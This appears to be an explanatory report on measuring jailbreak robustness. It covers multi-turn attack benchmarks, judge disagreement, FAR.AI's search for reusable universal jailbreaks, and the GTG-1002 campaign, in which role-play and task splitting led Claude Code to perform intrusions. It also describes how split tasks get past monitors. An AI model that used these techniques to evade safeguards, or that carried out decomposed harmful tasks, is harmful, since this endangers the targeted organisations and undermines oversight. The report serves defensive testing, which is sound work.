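Chain of Attack achieved 129 of the 159 goals with its own judge and the large budget. With the smaller budget and the same judge, it achieved 73. When it had the large budget but had to satisfy all three judges, it achieved 33, and with both limits it achieved 18. Requiring all three judges lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points, compared with about 35 for the smaller budget.

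Crescendo barely moves, from 24.1% to 18.3%. It goes from last place to second because the other scores collapse around it.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. With 159 goals, the margin of error on each rate is roughly four to eight points. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose by five points when its budget shrank, which is probably chance. X-Teaming's lead over Crescendo on GPT-5 under both limits could also be noise, and Crescendo did better on the other three models. A fall from 81.1% to 11.3% is far larger than the margin of error.

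The three-judge columns may be somewhat low, because the team rescored finished attacks, and an attack stops once its own judge scores it a success. If Chain of Attack had run with a stricter judge, it would have continued on some of the goals where it stopped, and it might have achieved a few more.

### Comparing vendors' claims

Someone could use MT-JailBench's results to quote a multi-turn attack success rate for GPT-5 anywhere between 7.6% and 81.1% without making anything up. A model developer has a reason to quote a figure near the bottom of that range, and a company that sells guardrails has a reason to quote one near the top.

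A loose test can also hide differences between models. With its own judge and the large budget, Chain of Attack scored 81.1% on GPT-5 and 83.7% on Llama-3-8B, so a buyer would conclude the two were about equally weak. Under both limits, the rates were 11.3% on GPT-5 and 34.6% on Llama-3-8B.

What counts as an attempt also varies between attacks. *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-turn defences, follows the published protocols and caps an attempt at seven turns for X-Teaming and ten for Crescendo, so three full attempts could mean 21 messages or 30. For attacks that can back up or stay on the same turn, it counts iterations instead. The simplest common unit is the number of messages the tested system received, which a buyer can request from every vendor.

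A buyer should also ask for the saved conversations, to rescore with its own judge. It is harder to adjust for a different budget afterwards. Counting only the successes within the first ten messages gives a rough idea of the score under a smaller budget, but an attacker who knew the limit would have used those messages differently. Logs also can't show how many more attacks would have succeeded with a larger budget. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such problems are often impossible to correct later unless the testers logged the experiment in great detail.

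### Why judges disagree

MT-JailBench used GPT-4o for all three of its judges, each with different instructions. The Chain of Attack judge answers yes or no, and one of its worked examples counts a reply as a success when it opens with a refusal but then gives related harmful content. The Foot-in-the-Door judge also answers yes or no, but requires specific harmful details. The third judge rates replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The instructions differ on how to score partial answers, which are common in long conversations.

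The five-point judge consistently gave the lowest attack success rates. On Foot-in-the-Door attacks, the Chain of Attack judge gave a rate less than half that of Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. The team suspects that judges designed alongside an attack may overfit to it.

Requiring all judges to agree removes most false alarms but also discards real successes. Suppose that each of three judges catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 20% of failures, and that their errors are independent. All three would flag only 73% of the real successes (0.9³) and 0.8% of the failures (0.2³). Three judges built on the same model probably share many of their errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests and can't replace a check against human labels.

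Judges can differ even more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results with three judges. The crudest judge counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. By that standard, attacks that translated the request into a little-used language succeeded 96.0% of the time. When a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were, the success rate was 2.7%. Of the 50 final replies from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

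The same judge isn't always stricter, so a buyer can't simply adjust the score to compensate. In the same study, an attack based on nested fiction scored zero with a trained classifier and 37.3% with the language model. The choice of judge can also reverse the order of two products. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

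A business can check its own judge by having people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdict. The sample should include every model under comparison, every attack family, and every language that customers use, because error rates can differ between them. From the labels, the business can calculate the judge's TPR and FPR. Rearranging the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate then gives an estimate of the true rate:

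α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge reports a 20% success rate, catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the corrected estimate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 17.6%.

The judge's error rates have to be measured on the same unit as the result. If a test counts a goal as achieved when any of 50 replies passes, the judge has 50 chances to make a mistake on that goal, so error rates for single replies will greatly understate the error rate for the goal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects the best reply. They also suggest running the judge several times on the same replies, and again after superficial changes such as different formatting, to see whether its verdicts change. Where possible, the judge that guides the attack should not also produce the final score.

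### Which parts of an attack matter

To find out what made the attacks work, the Berkeley team swapped one part at a time while holding the others fixed. Swapping the part that writes the messages changed the success rate most, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. Methods that write each message after reading the last reply did better than those that plan the whole conversation in advance, which is further evidence that testers should adapt their attacks during the conversation.

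The team then combined strong parts into a new attack, which beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 models. The two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are more useful to defenders. X-Teaming succeeded 3.1% of the time on Sonnet and 0.6% on Haiku, while Crescendo succeeded 30.8% and 21.4% of the time. On GPT-5, however, X-Teaming did slightly better than Crescendo. A business that tested Sonnet with X-Teaming alone would have thought it almost immune, so any serious multi-turn test needs more than one kind of attacker.

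The researchers also compared a pool of different strategies, planned in advance, with repeated runs of a single fixed strategy. Over 15 runs, the two approaches reached similar success rates, but the fixed strategy got there sooner. Random variation between runs was about as effective as planning different strategies.

### The case for plain repetition

That result raises the possibility that multi-turn attacks succeed mainly because sending many messages to a model whose replies vary gives them many tries, and that the conversation itself adds little.

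If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it has about a 64% chance of reporting at least one jailbreak across 50 independent replies, even if the model never failed.

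Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which allowed roughly 50 tries each, the best method scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But if a method does no better than plain repetition, its score is not evidence that its technique has any effect.

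The researchers got that result at a temperature of 2.0, which makes replies far more random than they would be in a normal product. Nguyen and colleagues used a more ordinary 0.8. They sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model of the same size, 100 times each. On a single try, none of the requests had succeeded. With 100 tries, the keyword check counted all of them as successes, the trained classifier 80% and the language-model judge 50%. One author read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. Repetition had a real effect, but more than half of the keyword check's 100% seems to have come from counting incoherent text as success.

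Both experiments used a model from 2023. Repeating a request can help only if a single try has some chance of success, and a newer model may refuse a blunt request so reliably that 50 more tries gain almost nothing. That leaves more room for the conversation to make a difference, but businesses would have to measure whether it does on each product.

### Why the real curve is lower

The figure of 64% assumes that every goal is equally hard. In practice a model may refuse some requests every time and answer others quite often, and then the same average leads to a much lower total. In each row of this table, a single try succeeds 2% of the time on average:

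| How the 2% is spread over the goals | Achieved within 10 tries | Achieved within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 2% chance | 18% | 64% |
| Half the goals have a 4% chance, the rest none | 17% | 44% |
| A tenth of the goals have a 20% chance, the rest none | 9% | 10% |

In the last row, the attacker quickly achieves all the easy goals, and further tries are wasted on goals it can never achieve. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ flattens as *p* rises, so averaging it over unequal goals always gives a lower value than calculating it at the average *p*. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studies this effect in attacks that repeatedly send random variations of a prompt. Averaging over prompts of different difficulty produces a slow climb that can look like a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the tries brings a similar proportional gain.

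Changing the spread can also raise the score while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of a model's replies, the success rate for single tries stayed around 20% except at the highest settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed. More goals had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. A business that tests at low randomness and deploys at a higher setting could miss this increase if it sends each prompt only once.

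A tester can avoid the formula's assumptions by saving many tries per goal and calculating the result from those. If *s* of *M* saved tries succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *s*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 4 successes in 100 tries, a random ten contain a success about 35% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this calculation together with the expected position of the first success, (*M* + 1) / (*s* + 1), which here is about the twentieth try. Averaging the first figure over all the goals gives a curve of success against budget.

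All of this requires the tries to differ from one another. One arm of that study used a fixed prompt and turned off the model's randomness, so its hundred tries were nearly identical. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies for each goal and dividing by the number of tries. In its main tests, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A much lower figure in a business's own test might mean that the software is returning cached replies.

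### How much of the conversation an attack needs

If conversations matter, successful attacks should stop working when the earlier messages are removed. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this in October 2026. They took successful attacks, deleted the earliest attacker messages, and sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that still reaches the original score, within a tolerance ε:

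*H* = min { *k* : score from the last *k* messages ≥ original score − ε }

The ratio of *H* to the original number of messages is 1 when the attack needed all of them. For two-turn conversations, it averaged 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. A two-turn attack can only score 0.5 or 1, so the last message was enough by itself in 54% of cases with X-Teaming and 64% with TROJail. For longer conversations, the ratio was between about 0.5 and 0.6. In a larger run with 111 successful five-turn attacks, it was 0.51, or roughly two and a half messages out of five.

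Much of the conversation was unnecessary once the attacker had the final messages, but on average the longer attacks still needed more than one message. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the deleted turns to discover the later ones. For example, an attacker might learn from three refusals how to phrase a fourth message that works without those refusals in the chat.

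The ratio may also be a little too low. Replies vary, so each shorter version has some chance of succeeding by luck, and the method keeps the shortest version that works. Repeating each replay several times would reduce this problem, and the researchers suggest doing so to get more robust estimates.

MT-JailBench shows that the success rate of continued attacks depends on whether the attacker can undo failed turns. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, five turns of X-Teaming succeeded on 13.8% of goals. Five more turns raised the rate to 22.0% when the attacker had to continue the failed conversation, and to 33.9% when the attacker could rewind to a better point and drop messages that were no longer needed. Failed attempts left in the conversation seem to make later attempts less likely to succeed. If a product lets users edit earlier messages or open a new chat, its testers should be allowed to do the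 same.

### The equal-query control

Existing comparisons give mixed results. The strongest evidence against pure repetition comes from an experiment by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, in which escalation succeeded far more often than persistence. But the refusals the persistent attacker received stayed in the conversation and may have encouraged more refusals, so attempts in new conversations might have done better. *MultiBreak* found that the advantage of conversations grew with the number of turns, but it gave the single-turn attacker only one message per goal.

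*David vs. Goliath* (2026), on the other hand, trained an attacker to manipulate another AI agent and found little difference between single-message and multi-turn attacks. The attacker's best success rate on the hardest tasks during training was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that the better format depended on the task and the model, although conversations always uncovered some additional failures in later turns.

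A business can settle the question for its own product by extending the matched test suggested earlier from two attackers to three, each with the same number of messages, say 20 per goal:

| Attacker | What the attacker does | What the tested system sees |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Sends the same request again, unchanged | Only the current message |
| Revise | Reads each reply and rewrites the request | Only the current message |
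| Converse | Reads each reply and writes the next message | The whole conversation |

The only difference between the second and third attackers is whether the system has the history. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a similar design. It gives multi-turn attacks one conversation of up to five turns and adjusts its single-turn attacks to use roughly as many calls to the model. For example, one single-turn attack can revise its prompt up to five times, but the model has no record of the earlier attempts.

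If all three attackers do about equally well, repetition explains the result, and the business should look first at rate limits and at detecting users who keep sending the same request. If "revise" beats "repeat", the attacker is learning from the replies, and the model probably needs training on a wider range of phrasings. If "converse" beats "revise", the conversation history itself is weakening the system, and a safeguard that reads one message at a time is unsuitable.

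The best way to compare the attackers is goal by goal. Suppose that out of 100 goals, "converse" achieves 18 that "revise" doesn't, "revise" achieves 6 that "converse" doesn't, and the two have the same result on the other 76. If the attackers were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A split of 9 to 6 would often occur by chance, so the business would need to test more goals before changing anything.

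Attacks that use the same number of messages can take different amounts of computation, because each new message is sent with all the earlier text and some attackers call other models many times between messages. Cost in dollars captures more of this difference.

### What every result must report

Ulurmak and Kurban call for attempt budgets that testers fix in advance. This prevents a team from continuing until it gets an impressive number, or from stopping early when the number looks good. Each result should then come with these six details:

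| Detail | What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The most turns allowed in one conversation, and the most messages allowed per goal | Both MT-JailBench budgets had five turns, but one allowed 50 messages and the other 10 |
| Retries | How often the attacker may resend or reword a message on the same turn | Each retry is another chance for the model to slip |
| Resets | Whether the attacker may start again, rewind or delete earlier messages | Rewinding and trimming the history raised X-Teaming's rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 22.0% to 33.9% |
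| Visible feedback | Whether the attacker sees full replies, refusal notices or the judge's scores | An attacker who sees the judge's scores can aim at the judge's mistakes |
| Judge | The model or people used, the version, the instructions and the measured error rates | Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 20.8% on GPT-5 when three judges had to agree |
| Success criterion | What counts as harmful, the score needed, and whether the rate counts replies, conversations or goals | Translation attacks scored 96.0% when any reply without a refusal phrase counted |

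A business can report most of this in a few lines. For the strictest test of GPT-5 above, it could write: "Chain of Attack achieved 18 of 159 HarmBench goals. It had at most five turns and ten messages per goal, with three retries per turn and no restarts. The attacker received only the text of the replies. A goal counted as achieved if GPT-4o rated the result a success under all three sets of judging instructions."

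## What it costs to find a reusable jailbreak: FAR.AI's tests of four models

The same attack success rate can come from many attacks that each worked once or from a few that work almost every time. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit in Berkeley, looked for these reliable attacks by trying 1,500 combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models. It found hundreds of weaknesses to such attacks in two models and none in the other two.

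### Why one technique can matter more than an average

Suppose a tester tries 100 jailbreak techniques on two products, using the same set of harmful requests. On product A, every technique works on 10% of the requests. On product B, ten techniques work on every request and the other 90 never work. Both products have an attack success rate of 10%.

An attacker who finds one of the ten techniques for product B can use it on any later request, usually on the first try, and can share it with others. Against product A, the attacker has to search again for almost every request, and each failed attempt gives the monitoring team a chance to notice the attack.

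A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares it to a "reusable key". Reusability also matters for ordinary business risks. A retailer should worry more about a trick that gets its assistant to approve any refund than about one that worked on a single order.

### How FAR.AI searched

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe a toolkit of 67 techniques, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The team adapted them instead of copying them because developers tend to patch widely circulated prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request and can work alone. The rest add something to the request, change its form or follow it with a prepared message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million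 valid ways.

A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets covered the 23 request-carrying techniques about evenly. The targets were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The team wrote 72 harmful requests for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

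Running every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team filtered the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model, and only the combinations that passed went on to the next stage. A combination counted as universal if it reached the 75% threshold in at least one domain.

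These attacks were not iterative. Some included a follow-up message, but the team wrote it in advance and sent it whatever the model replied. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from the model's replies because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledges that this is not the hardest possible test.

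### Hundreds on two models, none on the others

| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert-guided (500 tried) | Total | Estimated cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The team also sent each request ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once on 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Repetition alone gained very little here, though it had worked well against models from 2023, so the successful jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini were due to the techniques rather than to repeated attempts.

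The two models that held up blocked requests at different points. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's systems rejected all of them before Claude Fable 5 began to answer. OpenAI's systems rejected most of the biological and cyber requests that early, but under 3% of the chemical ones, leaving the model or later checks to refuse the rest.

Like HarmBench, the test used only harmful requests, so it can't measure over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones, and that they can hinder honest users.

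A newer version of a model can become harder to jailbreak in one domain but not in others. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but it found at least as many on Grok 4.5 in each of the other four domains. Businesses that retest after an upgrade should compare results by type of harm as well as by attack family.

### The judge probably missed some

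Three automated raters scored each reply for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and an attack counted as successful only if all three passed the reply. Timm and colleagues checked the raters against human labels on 600 replies. The raters wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

That miss rate makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. With the earlier correction formula, the true success rate behind a measured 75% is

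(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.98

A combination that really worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% on average. It would usually pass the first two stages and fail the last. The team acknowledges that it may have undercounted jailbreaks.

The biology results are the least certain. The raters missed 20 of 60 successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and missed successes may be part of the reason. They can't be the whole reason, because ten combinations did pass on Grok 4.3, and strong attacks may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. All four developers also blocked most of the biological requests before the model answered.

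The check is less informative about the two strongest models. It used their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and according to the final human labels, none of the 200 replies from them was a successful jailbreak. The team therefore could not measure how often the judge misses jailbreaks of such models. Human labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 replies as jailbroken, none of which the judge had flagged, but a blind second review reversed all five labels.

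### Dividing the work between programs and people

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, about 12 times the share for random combinations (about 6%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, about 26 times the share for random ones (1.8%). The red-teamer's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

However, random search pointed to the same weak spots. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain, the success rates of the two searches had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the pairings fell in nearly the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on known weaknesses and didn't find different ones. But the study's design made that result likely, because the red-teamer had to use the same 67 techniques as the program and spread the attempts evenly over the 23 that carry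 the request, which left little room to discover anything new.

For a business, this suggests starting with an automated random search. The search shows which types of harm are poorly defended and, because it varies the techniques independently, which techniques raise the success rate and which have no effect. A person can then work on the weak areas, adapting to the model's replies and trying techniques that aren't on the known list, a flexibility that matters most when the search finds nothing.

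Timm and colleagues have good reason to recommend testing combinations of techniques. Techniques often work better together, and a test suite that tries each known technique alone would miss those cases. But with only one red-teamer, nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from general expertise and how much from this person's experience with these techniques.

### What the dollar figures measure

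FAR.AI calculated the costs of $58 and $278 per jailbreak by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The per-jailbreak costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out the work of building those tools. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

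FAR.AI's report shows that $58 was enough to find an attack that is universal in at least one domain, but neither search found a universal attack for biology on Grok 4.5. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's post that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may include many near-copies. The report therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first one. Roughly,

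cost = price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

with an adjustment for near-copies. The simulated attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Confirming a survivor takes 103 requests, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. If one combination in ten survives the first check, the average is 8 + 0.1 × (103 − 8), or 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103. The quick check cut the typical cost on Grok 4.5 from $925 to $164. A business can save money on its own tests in the same way.

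By this method, the first universal jailbreak cost $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The models rank in the same order under both methods, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by simple division, at $24, but its most expensive by the second method, excluding biology. The ranking of the models is therefore reliable, but the headline gap of more than a hundredfold is only a rough estimate.

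FAR.AI calculated the $14,200 differently because there were no successes to divide by. It took the highest success rate that its result could not rule out and calculated what a search would cost at that rate. The same figure appears wherever random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It reflects how extensively FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

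### What a null result supports

Suppose a share *p* of all the combinations that the program could draw are universal jailbreaks. The chance that *n* independent draws contain none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

For 1,000 draws, the bound is about 0.3%, well below the 6.3% measured on Grok 4.5. But the program was choosing from more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The search therefore can't rule out that hundreds of thousands of combinations work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

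The judge can also miss jailbreaks, which loosens the bound further. If the whole procedure recognises only a share *d* of the universal jailbreaks it draws, the bound becomes 3 / (*n* × *d*). At *d* = 0.5, it doubles to 0.6%. The red-teamer's 500 failures are also good evidence, but they can't tighten the bound because they were not random draws.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation sets a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If each draw has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding within 100 draws, which is less than a third of the average number needed.

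The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same toolkit. It doesn't cover people who adapt their attacks to the model's replies, and such people have broken GPT-5.6. Penligent, a security vendor, citing the system card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was shown, and the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI had also run automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using over 700,000 GPU-hours.

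Five days after FAR.AI published its result of zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cited a universal jailbreak that had gotten the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he evidently saw no contradiction. He and Barton-Cooper don't say who found the jailbreak. It may be one of the Institute's attacks from before launch, in which case OpenAI had probably fixed it by the time FAR.AI ran its tests.

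The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the Institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and FAR.AI later tried 1,500 combinations and found nothing. The updates may have worked, or the experts may have used methods that fixed combinations can't reproduce. The repeated successes against GPT-5.6 make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

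The Institute measures effort in expert time, which suits iterative attacks better than the price of random prompts. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although his team eventually broke every system it tested. A business that finds no jailbreak can report both the number of random combinations it tried and the hours a skilled person spent trying to do better.

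### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, with the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of the toolkit's jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard covers only fixed attacks, so a model can meet it and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

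Timm and colleagues describe the standard as a minimum that doesn't guarantee a model is secure. If a model fails, people can break it with accessible methods that other developers already defend against. The report recommends several layers of defence: monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs using the conversation history, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. It also recommends turning successful jailbreaks into reusable tests.

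FAR.AI argues that developers could meet the standard at low cost with published methods. Two companies met it, so it is achievable. But the team didn't switch the defences off one at a time, so the test doesn't show which ones mattered or what they cost. FAR.AI also tests models before release for many leading developers, some of which may have had a chance to defend against similar attacks.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A private buyer could do the same if its product touches these domains. For an airline or a shop, a pass is weak evidence that a system will handle refunds or customer data safely. The business could reuse the method, but it would need to build its own set of requests.

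No other standard is generally accepted yet. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### Other public trackers

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, but new versions arrive quickly. The Frontier Hazard Tracker from the safety startup Gray Swan already covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. Before using a score, buyers should check which model version it describes.

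Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks include prompt injection, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In those tests, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate on prompt injection doesn't show that Google has fixed the jailbreak weakness FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with only fixed attacks would miss. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection.

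Security vendors also run trackers, and their rankings can differ sharply. 0DIN's *LLM rankings* score models against researcher-confirmed exploits. GPT-5.4 topped the risk list, with 492 successes in 1,385 probes, or 36%. In Cisco's single-turn test, Conley and Chang measured 2.74% for the same model. Both figures could be right, because exploits already known to work are a much harder test than a broad set of prompts. Grok 4.7 ranked third on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which combine security and performance measures, although an earlier Grok did worst in FAR.AI's test.

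*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the engineering consortium MLCommons, breaks its results down by system, attack category and hazard. This is more useful to a buyer than a single rank, because the buyer can look up the hazards that matter for its own product.

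## Harmful tasks split across steps, tools and sessions: the espionage campaign of 2025

All of FAR.AI's test requests were obviously harmful, so a judge could decide from the reply whether the model had complied. Real attackers don't have to send such requests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. The group had split the work into tasks that each looked legitimate.

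### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

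The attack combined role-play with decomposition. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. Software built around Claude split each operation into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of the model without revealing the wider purpose.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The model reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The 80 to 90% is a share of the activity and is little guide to how much of it succeeded.

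Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. By then, the group had already launched its campaign. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic was investigating misuse of its own product, and it didn't publish the victims' names, its evidence that a state was responsible, or technical traces that other companies could look for in their logs. It inferred the model's share of the work from request rates and patterns of activity, but didn't explain the calculation. It also didn't say how many accounts the group used or which signal alerted it to the misuse. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring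 Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, write that Anthropic found the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, which is plausible but isn't stated in Anthropic's report.

Researchers have since shown in experiments that splitting a harmful task can get it past both models and monitors, so the lesson for testing depends less on trusting Anthropic's account.

### Message, conversation and account

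A monitor, or a judge in a test, can work at three scopes. Message scope covers one message and the reply. Conversation scope covers everything in one conversation, including any tool calls. Account or organisation scope also lets it compare separate conversations from one user or from everyone in the same organisation.

Suppose a company's office assistant can place orders of up to $1,000, and larger orders need a manager's approval. An employee wants a $2,700 standing desk and would rather not ask. He orders it in three parts at $900 each, starting a new conversation every time.

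| Scope | What the monitor reads | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Please order this desk frame for $900" | An order within the limit |
| Conversation | The employee compares two frames on Monday and orders one | An ordinary purchase |
| Account or organisation | A frame on Monday, a desktop on Wednesday and a motor on Friday, all for the same room | One $2,700 desk that needed approval |

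Nothing in Monday's conversation breaks the rule, so a more capable judge could not detect the violation from that conversation alone. A judge could have added up the three orders if the employee had placed them all in one conversation. If he had split them with a colleague, even his full account record would look fine, and the company would have to compare both accounts.

A red team that scores each conversation separately has the same problem. It would record three harmless conversations and no successful attack, even though the desk is on its way. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded therefore needs to see everything the attacker has at the end, but the monitor under test should see only what it would see in production.

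### What a wider view catches

Safety classifiers catch more harmful tasks when they read the whole conversation, but they can still miss most of them. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks divided into steps, tested existing classifiers on the steps without showing them what the agent did. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone. When given all the steps together, the best one flagged 27.03%. Three versions of another classifier did about equally badly, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, so their training data is a more likely cause than their size.

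Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by using several sessions. They divided two harmful projects into parts and gave the parts to nine models in a single prompt, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for the single prompt, 26% for the conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, which suggests that each part looked less harmful on its own. But the study covers only two projects, and splitting them made little difference with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

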